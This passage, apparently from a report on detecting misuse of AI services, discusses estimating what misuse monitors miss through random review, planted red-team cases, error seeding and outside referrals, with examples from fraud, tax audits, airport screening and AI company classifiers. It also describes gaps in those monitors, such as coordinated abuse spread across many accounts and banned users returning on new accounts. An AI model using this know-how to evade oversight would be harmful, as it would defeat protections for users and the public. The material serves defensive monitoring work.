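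This is direct evidence that a random sample of traffic can reveal what deployed classifiers miss. But the examples are mild, and the method depends on Claude's ratings, which Tamkin and colleagues treat as the truth for this comparison. If Claude and the classifiers both consider a kind of misuse harmless, the comparison won't reveal it. The correlation of 0.71 is also between cluster averages, so it can't be read as a catch rate.

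Clio can also show analysts patterns across many accounts. It found a large cluster in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were coordinating abuse and removed them. A reviewer who drew one of these accounts at random would probably have cleared it.

Rare misuse is harder to find this way, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio is not useful for isolated cases. In the invented example, 380 of the unflagged accounts engage in the unfamiliar kind of misuse. A sample of one conversation from each of 100,000 unflagged accounts would include about 38 of them, and some of the 38 sampled conversations would be innocent. Clio ordinarily discards small clusters to protect privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how to extract private information from the output of such systems,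 gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of a small cluster. Anthropic lifts this limit when it uses Clio for safety, but the 38 conversations could still be scattered among clusters of similar legitimate work.

Clustering and random review work well together. A team could use stratified sampling to review a few accounts from each cluster, and more from the clusters that look odd. The labels would then come from the reviewers' verdicts rather than Claude's ratings.

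### The theory of one-sided feedback

Learning theorists call this problem *apple tasting*. A learner sees a sequence of apples, some rotten, and decides whether to taste or discard each one. Tasting a rotten apple and discarding a good one are both mistakes, but the learner never finds out whether a discarded apple was good. For a misuse team, tasting an apple means examining an account, and the good apples are the misuse accounts.

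Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, describe a result that David Helmbold and colleagues published in 2000. Suppose that a learner who always hears the right answer would make at most *M*₊ false alarms and *M*₋ misses. With one-sided feedback, a randomised version of the same learner can keep the expected number of mistakes over *T* cases to at most

*M*₊ + 2√(*T* × *M*₋).

The second term can be understood as the mistakes that result from having to explore. Suppose the learner examines, with probability *p*, each case it would otherwise skip. Over *T* cases, it makes at most *pT* unnecessary examinations. On average it overlooks about 1/*p* positive cases for each one it examines and learns from, so it misses about *M*₋/*p* in total. The sum of unnecessary examinations and misses is smallest when *p* = √(*M*₋/*T*), which gives the second term.

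With a million cases, ten possible false alarms and four possible misses, the best *p* is 0.2%. The learner then makes about 2,000 exploratory examinations and up to 2,000 misses. Together with the ten false alarms, these add up to at most 4,010 mistakes, compared with 14 under full feedback. This bound grows only with the square root of the number of cases, so it roughly doubles when there are four times as many cases, and the maximum share of mistakes falls. Without exploration, mistakes can grow in proportion to the number of cases, as in the example from Jiang and colleagues where the model never corrected its first error. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) classifies the problem as easy, the second of four classes of difficulty that theorists call trivial, easy, hard and hopeless.

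Learning from one-sided feedback is much harder when positive cases are rare. Raman and colleagues consider a setting with infinitely many kinds of case, exactly one of which is positive. With full feedback, a learner needs only one mistake to identify the positive kind. With one-sided feedback, the expected number of mistakes grows with the square root of *T*, whatever algorithm the learner uses. If every kind but one is positive, a single mistake is enough even with one-sided feedback. Misuse monitoring is more like the first setting, since nearly all kinds of activity are harmless.

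The theory supports exploring at a low, steady rate, but it doesn't determine what rate a company should choose. It assumes that an unnecessary review is as bad as a missed weapons case and that every examination reveals the truth. In the standard version, cases also arrive one at a time, whereas a misuse team can choose from a log of past activity. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a closer version, in which the learner picks the next case from a fixed collection.

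### Why a cut-off can stop a model from improving

Kilbertus and colleagues show how a fixed cut-off can keep a decision-maker from finding a better rule. A lender with perfect knowledge would profit most from a fixed cut-off, but it is hard to find the right one from data that another cut-off produced.

They illustrate this with a simulated new bank that makes a profit if borrowers repay at least 70% of its loans. The bank first lends only to people above some credit score, then uses their repayment records to set a new lending rule. The researchers drew 10,000 applicants for each starting score. Starting scores of 650 or higher led to essentially useless lending rules, however much data the bank collected, because it saw too little of how repayment varies with credit score. Some lower starting scores led to nearly optimal rules.

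A lenient start doesn't remove the problem entirely. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that if the starting rule is too strict, and no new rule accepts anyone the previous one rejected, the sequence never reaches the best rule. Some common learning methods behave this way because they change a model only where it makes errors on its training data, so a model that fits the visible cases perfectly stops changing.

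Their remedy is to give every kind of applicant some chance of acceptance. They prove that data from such a policy is enough, in principle, to find rules as close to the best one as desired. The lender can still accept strong applicants every time and experiment only with the others. Similarly, a misuse team could examine every account above the cut-off and a small random share of those below it.

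The proof does not account for what it takes to gather enough data, and Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge that their method may need a great deal. Rateike and colleagues found that policies trained this way could treat the same person very differently at different times, and that also using the unlabelled cases made training steadier.

Economic reasoning can also favour stopping. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, considers a decision-maker who chooses whether to accept people with no distinguishing features, without knowing what share of them would succeed. If later rewards count for less than earlier ones, the best policy is to accept people at first and stop for good once the results look bad enough. The success rate needed to keep accepting people rises as evidence accumulates. If only the long-run average reward matters, the best policy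 never stops accepting people entirely.

A misuse team that followed the first policy would stop reviewing a kind of activity after enough reviews found nothing. But Wei assumes that the true success rate never changes, whereas a cluster that was harmless last year may not be harmless now. It therefore makes sense to review such activity less often without stopping entirely.

### Evidence from card fraud

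The theory predicts that exploration eventually helps, but a replay of real card transactions by Carcillo and colleagues shows that it may not help at a budget a business would accept. They used 12 million transactions over 60 days from the payment company Worldline, about 0.2% of them fraudulent. Investigators could check only 100 cases a day. The researchers compared using all 100 checks on the highest-risk transactions with using 95 on those and five on exploration. They retrained the model each day on the new labels and repeated the simulation 20 times.

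Exploration alone did not improve fraud detection. Choosing the five checks at random or by anomaly score did significantly worse than checking only the highest risks. Exploration also did not help in a second experiment, which counted fraudulent cards instead of transactions. Carcillo and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of fraud and the small exploration budget.

The arithmetic supports their explanation. Five random checks a day come to 300 over the whole period, and at a fraud rate of 0.2%, those would find 0.6 cases on average. The experiment therefore had almost no chance of showing a benefit from random exploration, while the model lost 300 labels from high-risk transactions, where fraud was much more common. The experiment also measured success by overall detection, such as the share of fraud among the 100 highest-ranked transactions, so a new kind of fraud could have gone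 unnoticed without changing the results much. Still, the researchers chose five checks a day as the kind of effort Worldline could ask of its investigators, so doing many more would be difficult in practice.

The best method in the transaction experiment seems to contradict the advice against counting unexamined cases as benign. Each day, the researchers added 1,000 random unexamined transactions to the training data and labelled them all genuine. This raised precision among the top 100 by 5.84%. About two in every 1,000 labels were wrong, but the rest gave the model examples of ordinary transactions, which high-risk checks rarely provide. A monitor probably needs such examples too. However, the low error rate is an average over all transactions, and nearly all of these labels would be wrong for a pattern of behaviour that is mostly misuse.

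In later work, Tax and colleagues still list the trade-off between catching fraud now and learning about new fraud among the field's practical challenges. They also note that the usual mathematical models of exploration don't quite fit fraud detection, because rejecting a transaction provides no information.

### Evidence from tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has put far more effort into random checks. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) describes its two kinds of audit. Operational audits target returns that are likely to bring in unpaid tax. Research audits cover a stratified random sample of about 15,000 returns a year to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. The IRS also uses the research audits to train a scoring system that selects returns for some operational audits. A misuse team would need the same arrangement, with unflagged cases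 continually supplying labels for the model that does the flagging.

The study examines whether a single set of audits could both bring in revenue and give a reliable estimate for the whole population. The researchers test methods on data from past research audits, treating the audited taxpayers as the full population. These tests are simulations, so they don't show how taxpayers or auditors would respond to a new system. But because the returns came from a random sample, the researchers know the outcome even for returns that a targeted method would have skipped. An AI company that reviewed a large random sample could compare selection methods in the same way.

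A company can also use such data to check whether it is looking in the right places. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) reports a mismatch between where the IRS audits and where noncompliance occurs. Budget cuts reduced the overall audit rate for individual returns from 1% in 2010 to 0.5% in 2016, and the rate fell most for people earning between $1 million and $5 million.

Random audits are probably easier to justify for taxes than for AI misuse. Unpaid tax is not rare (the estimated tax gap was $441 billion), but 15,000 random reviews in the invented example would find only seven or eight misuse accounts. Even so, the IRS has reduced its random sample in recent years and is under pressure to reduce it further. An AI company's exploration budget would face the same pressure, since most of its reviews would find no misuse.

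### Privacy of users under no suspicion

In a random review, employees read the conversations of people who have given no cause for suspicion. In the invented example, about 1,999 of the 2,000 randomly chosen accounts belong to such people. Their conversations may include medical problems or confidential business plans.

A second signal lowers the number of innocent people reviewed per case found from about 2,000 to about 166. But it concentrates the intrusion on a smaller group, whose members each have a 4% chance of review instead of 0.2%. If the signal depends on language or nationality, the company would need a good reason for watching some communities 20 times as closely as it would under a random draw.

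Clio partly protects privacy by showing analysts descriptions of clusters instead of conversations. It instructs the summarising model to leave out private details, discards small clusters, and uses another model to check the descriptions. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no clusters that contained private information. They caution that formal privacy guarantees are hard to apply to free text. The existence of *CLIOPATRA* suggests that outsiders take the risk of leaks seriously.

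These protections don't fully carry over to misuse monitoring. For safety purposes, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster size and the final check, and authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts, which the company must do to ban anyone. Its safeguards here are strict access limits and manual review by a small number of designated staff. Whether that is acceptable depends on what users have agreed to and how serious the misuse is, so a random review for bioweapons work is easier to defend than one for spam.

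A company can reduce the intrusion further by having a language model read the sampled accounts first and passing only the doubtful ones to human reviewers. The company also has to send reviewers a random share of the accounts the model cleared. Otherwise the model's verdicts become the labels, and any misuse the model fails to recognise remains hidden.

### The cost of reviews that find nothing

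If reviewing an account takes half an hour, 2,000 reviews take one person about half a year of work. In the invented example, that person would confirm 500 cases by reviewing flagged accounts, but only one by reviewing random unflagged accounts. A manager who judges investigators by the number of accounts they ban will see the unflagged reviews as a waste of time.

The comparison leaves out what the company learns about the monitor's blind spots. The 500 cases reveal little about them, whereas a random sample lets the company estimate an upper limit on the misuse the monitor missed, even if the sample contains none. But the objection holds for very small budgets. With 100 random reviews per round, the team would find a case in about one round in 20 and learn almost nothing from any one round. It would do better to use a second signal to choose most of its reviews and to combine the results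 of many rounds.

Language models make the first stage much cheaper. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a Clio run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that rate, summarising one conversation from each of the 998,000 unflagged accounts would cost about $490, and human judgement would be the main expense.

Random review also produces mistaken verdicts. If reviewers wrongly judge 1% of innocent accounts to be misuse, a random review of 2,000 accounts produces about 20 false cases and one real one. Banning the innocent users would be unjust, and training the monitor on the false labels would make it worse. A second reviewer should check every positive verdict independently. If the second reviewer has the same error rate and the two make unrelated mistakes, only about one false case will remain for every five such reviews.

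### Reviewers who do not recognise unfamiliar misuse

All the calculations above assume that reviewers recognize misuse when they see it, but they may not, especially if nobody has described that kind of misuse to them. Tax and colleagues mention that manual investigations can miss fraud because investigators lack time or because the fraud is well hidden.

Suppose the team spends its 2,000 reviews on the group with the second signal, but the reviewers recognise only half of the misuse they see. They find six cases instead of 12 and estimate that the group contains 150 misuse accounts instead of 300. The catch rate appears to be 77% but is really 50%. The six misuse accounts they missed enter the training data as examined and cleared. That is worse than leaving them unexamined, because engineers trust these labels and give each one the weight of 25 accounts.

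Companies can make such errors less likely by giving reviewers access to linked accounts and to similar activity elsewhere. Reviewers can see more with that access, as the search-keyword network showed. Companies can also let reviewers answer "unsure", so that they don't have to clear an account they don't understand. When investigators discover a new kind of misuse, they can recheck cleared accounts and correct the labels. Rechecking requires the company to keep the conversations, which conflicts with the privacy of the people it cleared.

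When two reviewers read the same accounts, the team can see how often they disagree, but both may miss the same misuse because they share a gap in knowledge. To measure how much misuse reviewers miss, the queue needs to include some accounts whose true status the team already knows.

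## Planting red-team cases to test and train the monitor

A company can obtain accounts of known status by creating some itself. A *planted case* is an artificial instance of misuse that a red team, a group that acts like adversaries, adds to the stream of activity. Because the company knows that each planted case is misuse, it can count how many the monitor flags and how many the reviewers recognise. Engineers can also add planted cases to the training data so that the next monitor learns from kinds of misuse that investigators have rarely confirmed.

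### Why test cases and training cases must be separate

Engineers cannot reliably test a monitor on the same planted cases they used to train it. Suppose engineers in the invented example write 100 cases of the unfamiliar kind, train a new monitor on them and then test it on the same 100. The monitor might flag 95 and still catch only a small share of the 400 real accounts.

Dividing the cases at random between the two uses doesn't fully solve this, because red teams tend to write several versions of one scenario. If five versions of a scam go into training and five into the test, the monitor may score well only because it was trained on the same scam. It is safer to assign whole scenarios to one use or the other, and to have different people write the two sets.

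*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training, validation and test sets share no prompts, and every test set also differs in kind from the training data. For instance, the researchers trained only on short prompts but also tested on long ones. Existing probe designs did poorly on the long prompts, and testing only on short prompts would not have revealed this.

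Once a test is over, the team can move its cases into the training data. It can't move them back.

### Steps for planting test cases

1. The team lists the kinds of misuse it wants to test, using sources other than the company's past detections. These can include the company's policies, crimes that don't involve AI, and catalogues such as MITRE ATT&CK. Tampering with cloud infrastructure would be a good candidate, since it is common in real intrusions but was rare among the 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied.
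2. People who don't know how the monitor works write the cases. Writers who have seen its training data may imitate what it already catches. Each case needs a whole account with a history and some ordinary requests, since investigators judge accounts and not single messages.
3. A few people who hold a confidential list of the cases plant them without telling the engineers or investigators. The cases then go through every stage, from the flag to the investigator's verdict. The people with the list block any dangerous answers, and they step in before an investigator reports a planted account to the police or another company.
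4. The team records how far each case got and calculates the results separately for each kind of misuse. If the monitor flagged a case and an investigator cleared it, retraining the monitor will not fix the problem.
5. The team retires the cases. It deletes them from the counts of confirmed misuse and does not use them in another test, because investigators may remember them. SFU's *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, a teaching page on software testing, repeats a warning that applies here: people who insert faults on purpose risk leaving them there.

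A case that the monitor misses will normally never reach a reviewer, so this procedure tests reviewers mainly on misuse that the monitor detects easily. To test them on the rest, the team can plant cases directly in the queue for exploratory review. In the earlier illustration, the estimate for a group of accounts was half the true number because reviewers recognised only half of the misuse they saw. If the team had planted 20 cases in their queue and the reviewers had recognised ten, it would have known to double the estimate. The correction would still be rough, because ten out of 20 is compatible with a true recognition rate between 27% and 73%.

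### The error-seeding estimate

Software engineers developed a way to turn such counts into an estimate of everything a search has missed. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report for the US Air Force, credits the idea to H. D. Mills, who borrowed it from methods for counting wild animals. Someone secretly adds known errors to a program, and a tester then looks for errors without knowing which are artificial. If the tester finds artificial and real errors equally easily, then

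estimated total = real cases found × planted cases / planted cases found.

In the report's example, a program contains 20 planted errors and 80 real ones, but nobody knows the number of real errors. The tester finds 25 errors, six planted and 19 real, so the estimate is 19 × 20 / 6 ≈ 63 real errors, which is too low. If five of the 25 had been planted, the estimate would have been 80, and with four it would have been 105. When the numbers are small, a difference of one planted error changes the estimate a great deal.

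In the invented monitoring example, the monitor flags 500 real misuse accounts. The 25 cases that came only from referrals don't belong in the formula, because a planted case has no victim who could report it. Suppose the red team plants 100 cases, 90 that resemble familiar misuse and 10 that resemble the unfamiliar kind, and the monitor catches 80% of the first group and 5% of the second.

| Cases planted | Planted cases caught, on average | Real cases flagged | Estimated real total |
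|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 together | 72.5 | 500 | 690 |
| 90 familiar | 72 | 480 | 600 |
| 10 unfamiliar | 0.5 | 20 | 400 |

Scoring all the planted cases together gives a catch rate of about 72% instead of 50%, and so an estimate of 690 misuse accounts instead of 1,000. Scoring each kind separately gives the correct catch rates of 80% and 5%, and the account estimates for the two kinds add up to 1,000.

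The combined score would also have been right if the red team had planted 60 familiar and 40 unfamiliar cases, because that is the real mix. But the company doesn't know the real mix, and its confirmed cases suggest that only 7% of misuse is unfamiliar. A team that planted cases in proportion to those records would end up close to the 90 familiar and 10 unfamiliar cases in the table. The 1977 report describes the same problem in software, where the formula mostly estimates the number of easy-to-find errors when others are inherently harder to find.

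Ten unfamiliar cases are too few, because the monitor would miss all ten about 60% of the time, and the formula would then divide by zero. The 1977 report marks such categories "no estimate" and describes small numbers within categories as a major difficulty. On average, the monitor would catch five of 100 planted unfamiliar cases. Duran and Wiorkowski (1981), in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content*, show how to calculate confidence limits for the method. Five catches out of 100 would put the number of real unfamiliar accounts between about 180 and 1,200, allowing only for chance among the planted cases.

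The range is wide, but it shows that the monitor catches very little of this kind of misuse. Planting cases also takes much less work than randomly reviewing unflagged accounts, which would require about 10,000 reviews to find five cases of misuse. However, this shortcut depends on the planted cases being about as hard to catch as real ones, an assumption that a random review does not need.

### Evidence from airport X-ray screening

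Airports have tested this assumption more thoroughly than AI companies have. In *threat image projection*, a computer adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the security officer presses the button to report a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether the threat was artificial.

*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million such images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. The system added threats to 2.9% of bags. The researchers compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint in their baggage.

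Officers who detected more projected threats also did better in the covert tests. An officer whose hit rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. But officers found only 79% of the real items, a lower rate than for the projected threats. Buser and colleagues conclude that airports can use the projected threats to compare officers or track performance over time, but that an officer who detects 90% of them probably won't detect 90% of real ones. Catch rates on planted misuse are probably also more useful for comparing two monitors than for estimating how much misuse a company stops.

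The hit rate on projected images also rose over the four years. Officers may have become more skilled, but they may also have learned to recognize the images, and the data could not separate the two explanations. The airport reported replacing at least 10% of the images each year, so many could have stayed in use for years. As scores bunched near the top, the system needed more images to tell officers apart. In the first half-year, 93 images per officer were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which means that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between officers. By the last half-year, it took 189. A misuse team that keeps its old test cases can expect the same problem, and each of its investigators will probably see far fewer planted cases.

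Some projected threats are easy to recognise as artificial. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 images. They judged that 24% contained visible errors, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, and that 26% showed implausible situations, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Overall, 34% had at least one of these faults. The share was 8% when the system projected the threat into a bag or suitcase, but 65% when it projected it onto loose items in a tray. Planted misuse may similarly be more convincing in an account with plenty of ordinary activity than in a nearly empty one.

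Planted cases can also keep reviewers alert. People are worse at spotting things they rarely see, and airports project threats partly to counter this. Someone reviewing random unflagged accounts in the invented example would find misuse about once in 2,000 reviews. At the airport's rate, those 2,000 reviews would include about 60 planted cases. However, Buser and colleagues warn that officers may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it contains no artificial threat. Reviewers should therefore record their verdicts before they learn whether an account was planted.

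### What AI companies have published

AI companies have published more about training and testing monitors on artificial data than about planting cases unannounced. The closest public example is a classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. Anthropic developed it with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the country's nuclear weapons. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude and then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that separate possible weapons work from harmless discussion of nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

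FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that Anthropic tested the classifier on more than 300 synthetic prompts. The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Those results don't measure how much real misuse it would catch. The NNSA supplied both the indicators that shaped the classifier and the examples behind the test prompts, and Anthropic refined the classifier after the NNSA commented on earlier results. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) also says that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts for both training and testing, but doesn't make clear whether it kept separate sets.

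After deployment, Anthropic found that real conversations were more complex than its artificial ones. For example, the classifier wrongly flagged some discussions of Middle East news. It also caught prompts from Anthropic's red team, which was doing routine tests and didn't know the classifier was running. This resembles an unannounced planted test, but Anthropic doesn't say how many prompts the red team sent or how many the classifier missed, so the catch rate is unknown.

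Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers rely on synthetic training data. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests. An updated version did about as well on synthetic tests, with a 0.38% increase in refusals. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a later system flagged only 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all eight prohibited questions about weapons.

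A low flag rate shows that a monitor rarely disturbs users, but it doesn't measure how much misuse the monitor catches. The red-team results are more relevant, but they measure resistance to people trying to beat a known defence. A planted test measures how often the monitor detects ordinary misuse. Red-team counts can also be small. In one comparison, testers found 13 serious weaknesses in an older system over 695,000 queries and two in a newer design over 226,000. If the newer design had been no better, testers would still have found two or fewer about one time in five.

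### Training on artificial cases

Low-quality cases can make a monitor worse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper behind the first classifiers of that name, recommends checking that each artificial attack gets a harmful answer from a model without safeguards. It also recommends removing off-topic text and refusals, and avoiding borderline examples in the harmless set. Avoiding borderline examples reduces wrong labels, but it also makes the training data less like real traffic, where Anthropic found many borderline conversations.

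In *Generative AI for Encrypted Traffic Analysis* (2026), a classifier trained on synthetic network traffic was 93.1% accurate on real traffic, compared with 99.8% for one trained on real traffic. It performed worse on anomalous traffic than on normal traffic, which is a serious weakness in a monitor.

*Forensic-Oriented Intrusion Detection Using Synthetic Network Traffic Data and Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a smaller loss. On its main data set, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.96 when trained on synthetic data and 0.97 when trained on real data. F1 combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. Results on two other data sets differed substantially. When the researchers mixed real and synthetic data without controlling the share of each class, the score fell to 0.87. Engineers who add planted misuse to a training set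 should therefore decide what proportion of the set will be misuse, and then choose the monitor's cut-off again.

Both studies imitated known kinds of traffic, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar misuse. But planted training cases don't have to work perfectly to be useful. If they raised the catch rate for the unfamiliar kind from 5% to 30%, the next monitor would flag 120 of the 400 real accounts instead of 20. Investigators could then confirm those accounts, and the following round of training would have six times as many real examples from flags.

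### When a monitor learns the marks of artificial cases

Planted cases differ from real accounts in ways unrelated to misuse. The accounts may be new, or one language model may have written all of their messages in a similar style. If developers label every such account as misuse in the training data, a monitor can do well by recognising the red team's style. It would then catch more planted cases without catching more real misuse. *Synthetic Artifact Auditing* (2025) tests whether a classifier's developers trained it on model-written data by looking for the traces that such data leave in the classifier.

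The red team can test for this by making harmless accounts the same way it made the planted misuse, with the same writers and language models, but with ordinary content such as recipes and homework. In the invented example, the monitor flags 0.15% of real innocent accounts. If it flagged 20% of the artificial harmless ones, it would be reacting to something other than misuse. Engineers can then add some of these artificial accounts to the training data, labelled benign, and keep the rest for the next test.

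Before training the monitor, engineers can also look for the marks by training a separate classifier to distinguish artificial harmless accounts from real harmless ones. If the classifier's AUROC is near 1, the monitor could learn the difference too. A value near 0.5 is only moderately reassuring, since a larger monitor may pick up marks the classifier missed.

The most direct check uses real misuse that engineers have kept out of the training data. In the invented example, the company has 19 confirmed cases of the unfamiliar kind that the old monitor missed and that came only from referrals. If a new monitor flags 90 of 100 planted cases but only two of these 19, the planted cases are a poor imitation of that misuse. The 19 cases are a small and unusual sample, but a gap that large would be hard to explain by chance.

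### Misuse that the red team does not imagine

Red teams mostly write cases that somebody in the field has already imagined. Suppose that the 400 unfamiliar accounts in the invented example include 240 of kinds that the red team has imagined and 160 of kinds that nobody has. Even with a perfect set of planted cases, the company would estimate 840 misuse accounts, because the formula leaves out kinds that nobody planted.

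Outside specialists can make the list longer. The NNSA knows things about nuclear weapons that Anthropic could not have learned from its own investigations, though it had to choose indicators it was allowed to share. The choice of testers also affects how well a monitor appears to perform. Cunningham and colleagues report that participants in Anthropic's bounty programme found no universal way around an intermediate version of its classifiers, but expert testers outside the programme did. Specialists still share the assumptions of their field, and few organisations have comparable expertise in subjects such as romance scams in Bengali.

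The red team can also model cases on referrals. Such cases are based on real misuse that the monitor missed, so they are probably the best way to keep the test realistic. But they will over-represent misuse that has victims or other witnesses, and a team that copies the reports too closely will test only for those incidents.

Language models can produce many variations with little effort. *Improving Generalization on Cybersecurity Tasks with Multi-Modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) used three models to write 11,000 artificial attack samples in 11 categories. Using several models makes it less likely that all the samples share one style. But the researchers supplied the categories, so generating more samples would not have added new ones.

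The company may get a hint that its list is incomplete. If the monitor catches 5% of the 160 accounts engaged in the kind of misuse that nobody imagined, investigators will confirm eight cases that match nothing the red team has planted. The team should treat these cases as the start of a new category and write test cases for it in the next round. If the monitor catches none of the 160 and no outsider reports them, the planted tests won't reveal them, and the company can find them only by examining accounts that nobody suspected.

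## Using reports of misuse from outside the company

An outsider can report misuse without knowing what the monitor looks for. A fraud victim notices missing money, and a messaging platform notices suspicious behaviour among its own users, even if nobody at the AI company has thought of that kind of misuse. External referrals can therefore expose blind spots that a red team would not think of. Only three of the 58 published case studies counted earlier clearly began with such a referral.

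### How outside information has led to accounts

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp and uncovered a network of ChatGPT accounts that very likely originated in Cambodia. The operators wrote messages for fake dating profiles, posed as investment experts and police officers, and generated images of forged passports and legal notices. Investigators also found signs of human trafficking, such as records of workers' debts and fines, and advertisements that offered flights, meals and visas to people who took "chatter" jobs. Some users also had ChatGPT translate messages between staff and draft internal announcements, and a monitor given only one of those conversations could easily classify it as ordinary office work. OpenAI does not say whether its monitors had flagged any of these accounts before WhatsApp contacted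 the company.

A published report can help a company even if nobody sends it to them. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes accounts whose activity overlapped with that of hacking groups the security firms Proofpoint and Volexity had already reported. The operators wrote phishing emails and worked on malware, and their targets included Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. In at least one case, someone had registered a ChatGPT account with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI doesn't say that the firms' reports started its investigation, but a company can search its account records for such an address even if no monitor has flagged the account.

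Sometimes the outside information is a name in the news. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described one such case in a letter to Canada's minister of artificial intelligence. OpenAI's automated system had detected a ChatGPT account belonging to the perpetrator of the Tumbler Ridge tragedy, and OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 after human review. It did not tell the police because it had not identified the credible and imminent planning that its rules then required. After the perpetrator's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, although the company already had a system for spotting banned users who return.

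O'Leary does not say what the person did with the second account, or whether any other monitor had flagged it. The case is therefore evidence of a gap in recognising returning users, but can't be counted as a miss by a monitor that reads conversations. OpenAI promised to get better at detecting repeat violators and to periodically review the thresholds its automated systems use for potential violence.

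### Testing the monitor before training on a report

Once investigators have confirmed that a reported account involved misuse, the team should check whether the monitor had flagged it before the report came. In the invented example, outsiders report 50 accounts, and the monitor had already flagged 25 of them. That gives the true catch rate of 50%, whereas the company's confirmed cases gave 95%. The second figure is too high because the company found most of those cases through flags, while the outsiders in the example choose accounts without regard to flags.

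The result is also right for each kind of misuse. The monitor had flagged 24 of the 30 reported accounts of the familiar kind (80%) and one of the 20 of the unfamiliar kind (5%).

With only 50 reports, the estimated catch rate could be far off by chance. If the monitor flagged 25 of the reported accounts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. The range is wider if the accounts are related. If they came from ten networks of five accounts, and the monitor flagged either all or none of each network, the team would effectively have ten observations, and the range would be about 19% to 81%.

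Engineers should run this test before training on the reported accounts, because accounts used for training, like planted cases, are no longer a fair test. To test the next monitor as well, they can hold back some of the reported networks or wait for new reports. The 25 accounts that the monitor missed are the most useful for training, because engineers could not have found them through its flags.

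Flags raised after the report don't count as the monitor's detections. Investigators who receive a report may write a rule that catches related accounts the next day, and counting those accounts would credit the monitor for detections that resulted from the report. It also helps to look up the score the monitor gave the reported account at the time. If the score was just below the cut-off, lowering the cut-off may be enough to catch similar cases, while a score near zero points to a blind spot.

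The calculation also depends on investigators recognising reported misuse. Suppose they confirm all 25 flagged accounts but only 15 of the 25 unflagged ones, because the other 10 look innocent to them for the same reasons the monitor missed them. The catch rate would then appear to be 25 out of 40, or 63%. To avoid this, investigators should weigh the outsider's evidence, such as a victim's bank records, alongside the conversations.

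### Estimating the total from two lists

Reports can also help a company estimate how much misuse there is altogether. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, trace the idea to John Graunt, who used something similar to estimate the population of London in 1661. Biologists later used it to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then make a second catch. If half of the second catch carries a mark, the first catch probably contained about half of all the fish. In general,

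estimated total = first list × second list / overlap.

The company's first list is the 500 misuse accounts that the monitor flagged, and the second is the 50 that outsiders reported. Twenty-five accounts are on both lists, so the estimated total is 500 × 50 / 25 = 1,000, which is the true number. Allowing for chance, the total could be between about 780 and 1,400.

This is the same calculation as the error-seeding estimate, with reported accounts in place of planted ones. Reported accounts have the advantage of being real, but a company can't control what outsiders notice, whereas a red team can choose what it plants.

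The formula assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not change an account's chance of being on the other. The table shows how the estimate changes when that assumption fails. In every row, the true number of misuse accounts is 1,000 and the monitor catches 50% of them.

| Situation | Reported accounts | Already flagged | Apparent catch rate | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
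| Outsiders report 5% of each kind | 50 | 25 | 50% | 1,000 |
| Outsiders report 8% of familiar and 0.5% of unfamiliar misuse | 50 | 38.5 | 77% | 650 |
| Outsiders also report 25 accounts they learned about from the company | 75 | 50 | 67% | 750 |
| Bans halve the chance of a report on a flagged account | 37.5 | 12.5 | 33% | 1,500 |

In the second row, outsiders and the monitor are good at finding the same kind of account. The reports cover 48 familiar accounts but only two unfamiliar ones, so the monitor had already flagged most of the reported accounts. Separate estimates for each kind would be right on average, but the estimate for unfamiliar accounts would be based on only two reports. The monitor would usually have flagged neither account, and the formula would then divide by zero.

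Binette and Steorts prove that the two-list estimate is too low in large populations whenever some members are easier to find than others. In one of their illustrations, a fifth of the population appears on at least one list, and the estimate is 56% of the true total. They assume that each member is as easy to find for one list as for the other. If outsiders were best at finding what the monitor misses, the estimate would be too high. For example, if outsiders reported 2% of the familiar kind and 9.5% of the unfamiliar kind, the estimate would be about 2,200.

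The third row shows the effect of sharing information. After investigating the Cambodian network, OpenAI gave further threat signals to industry partners. If a partner uses those signals to find accounts and reports them back, the overlap grows even though the partner didn't find the accounts independently. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, call people who reach a second list by referral from the first "precaptured". In the fishing version, this would mean setting aside part of the first catch and counting it in the second.

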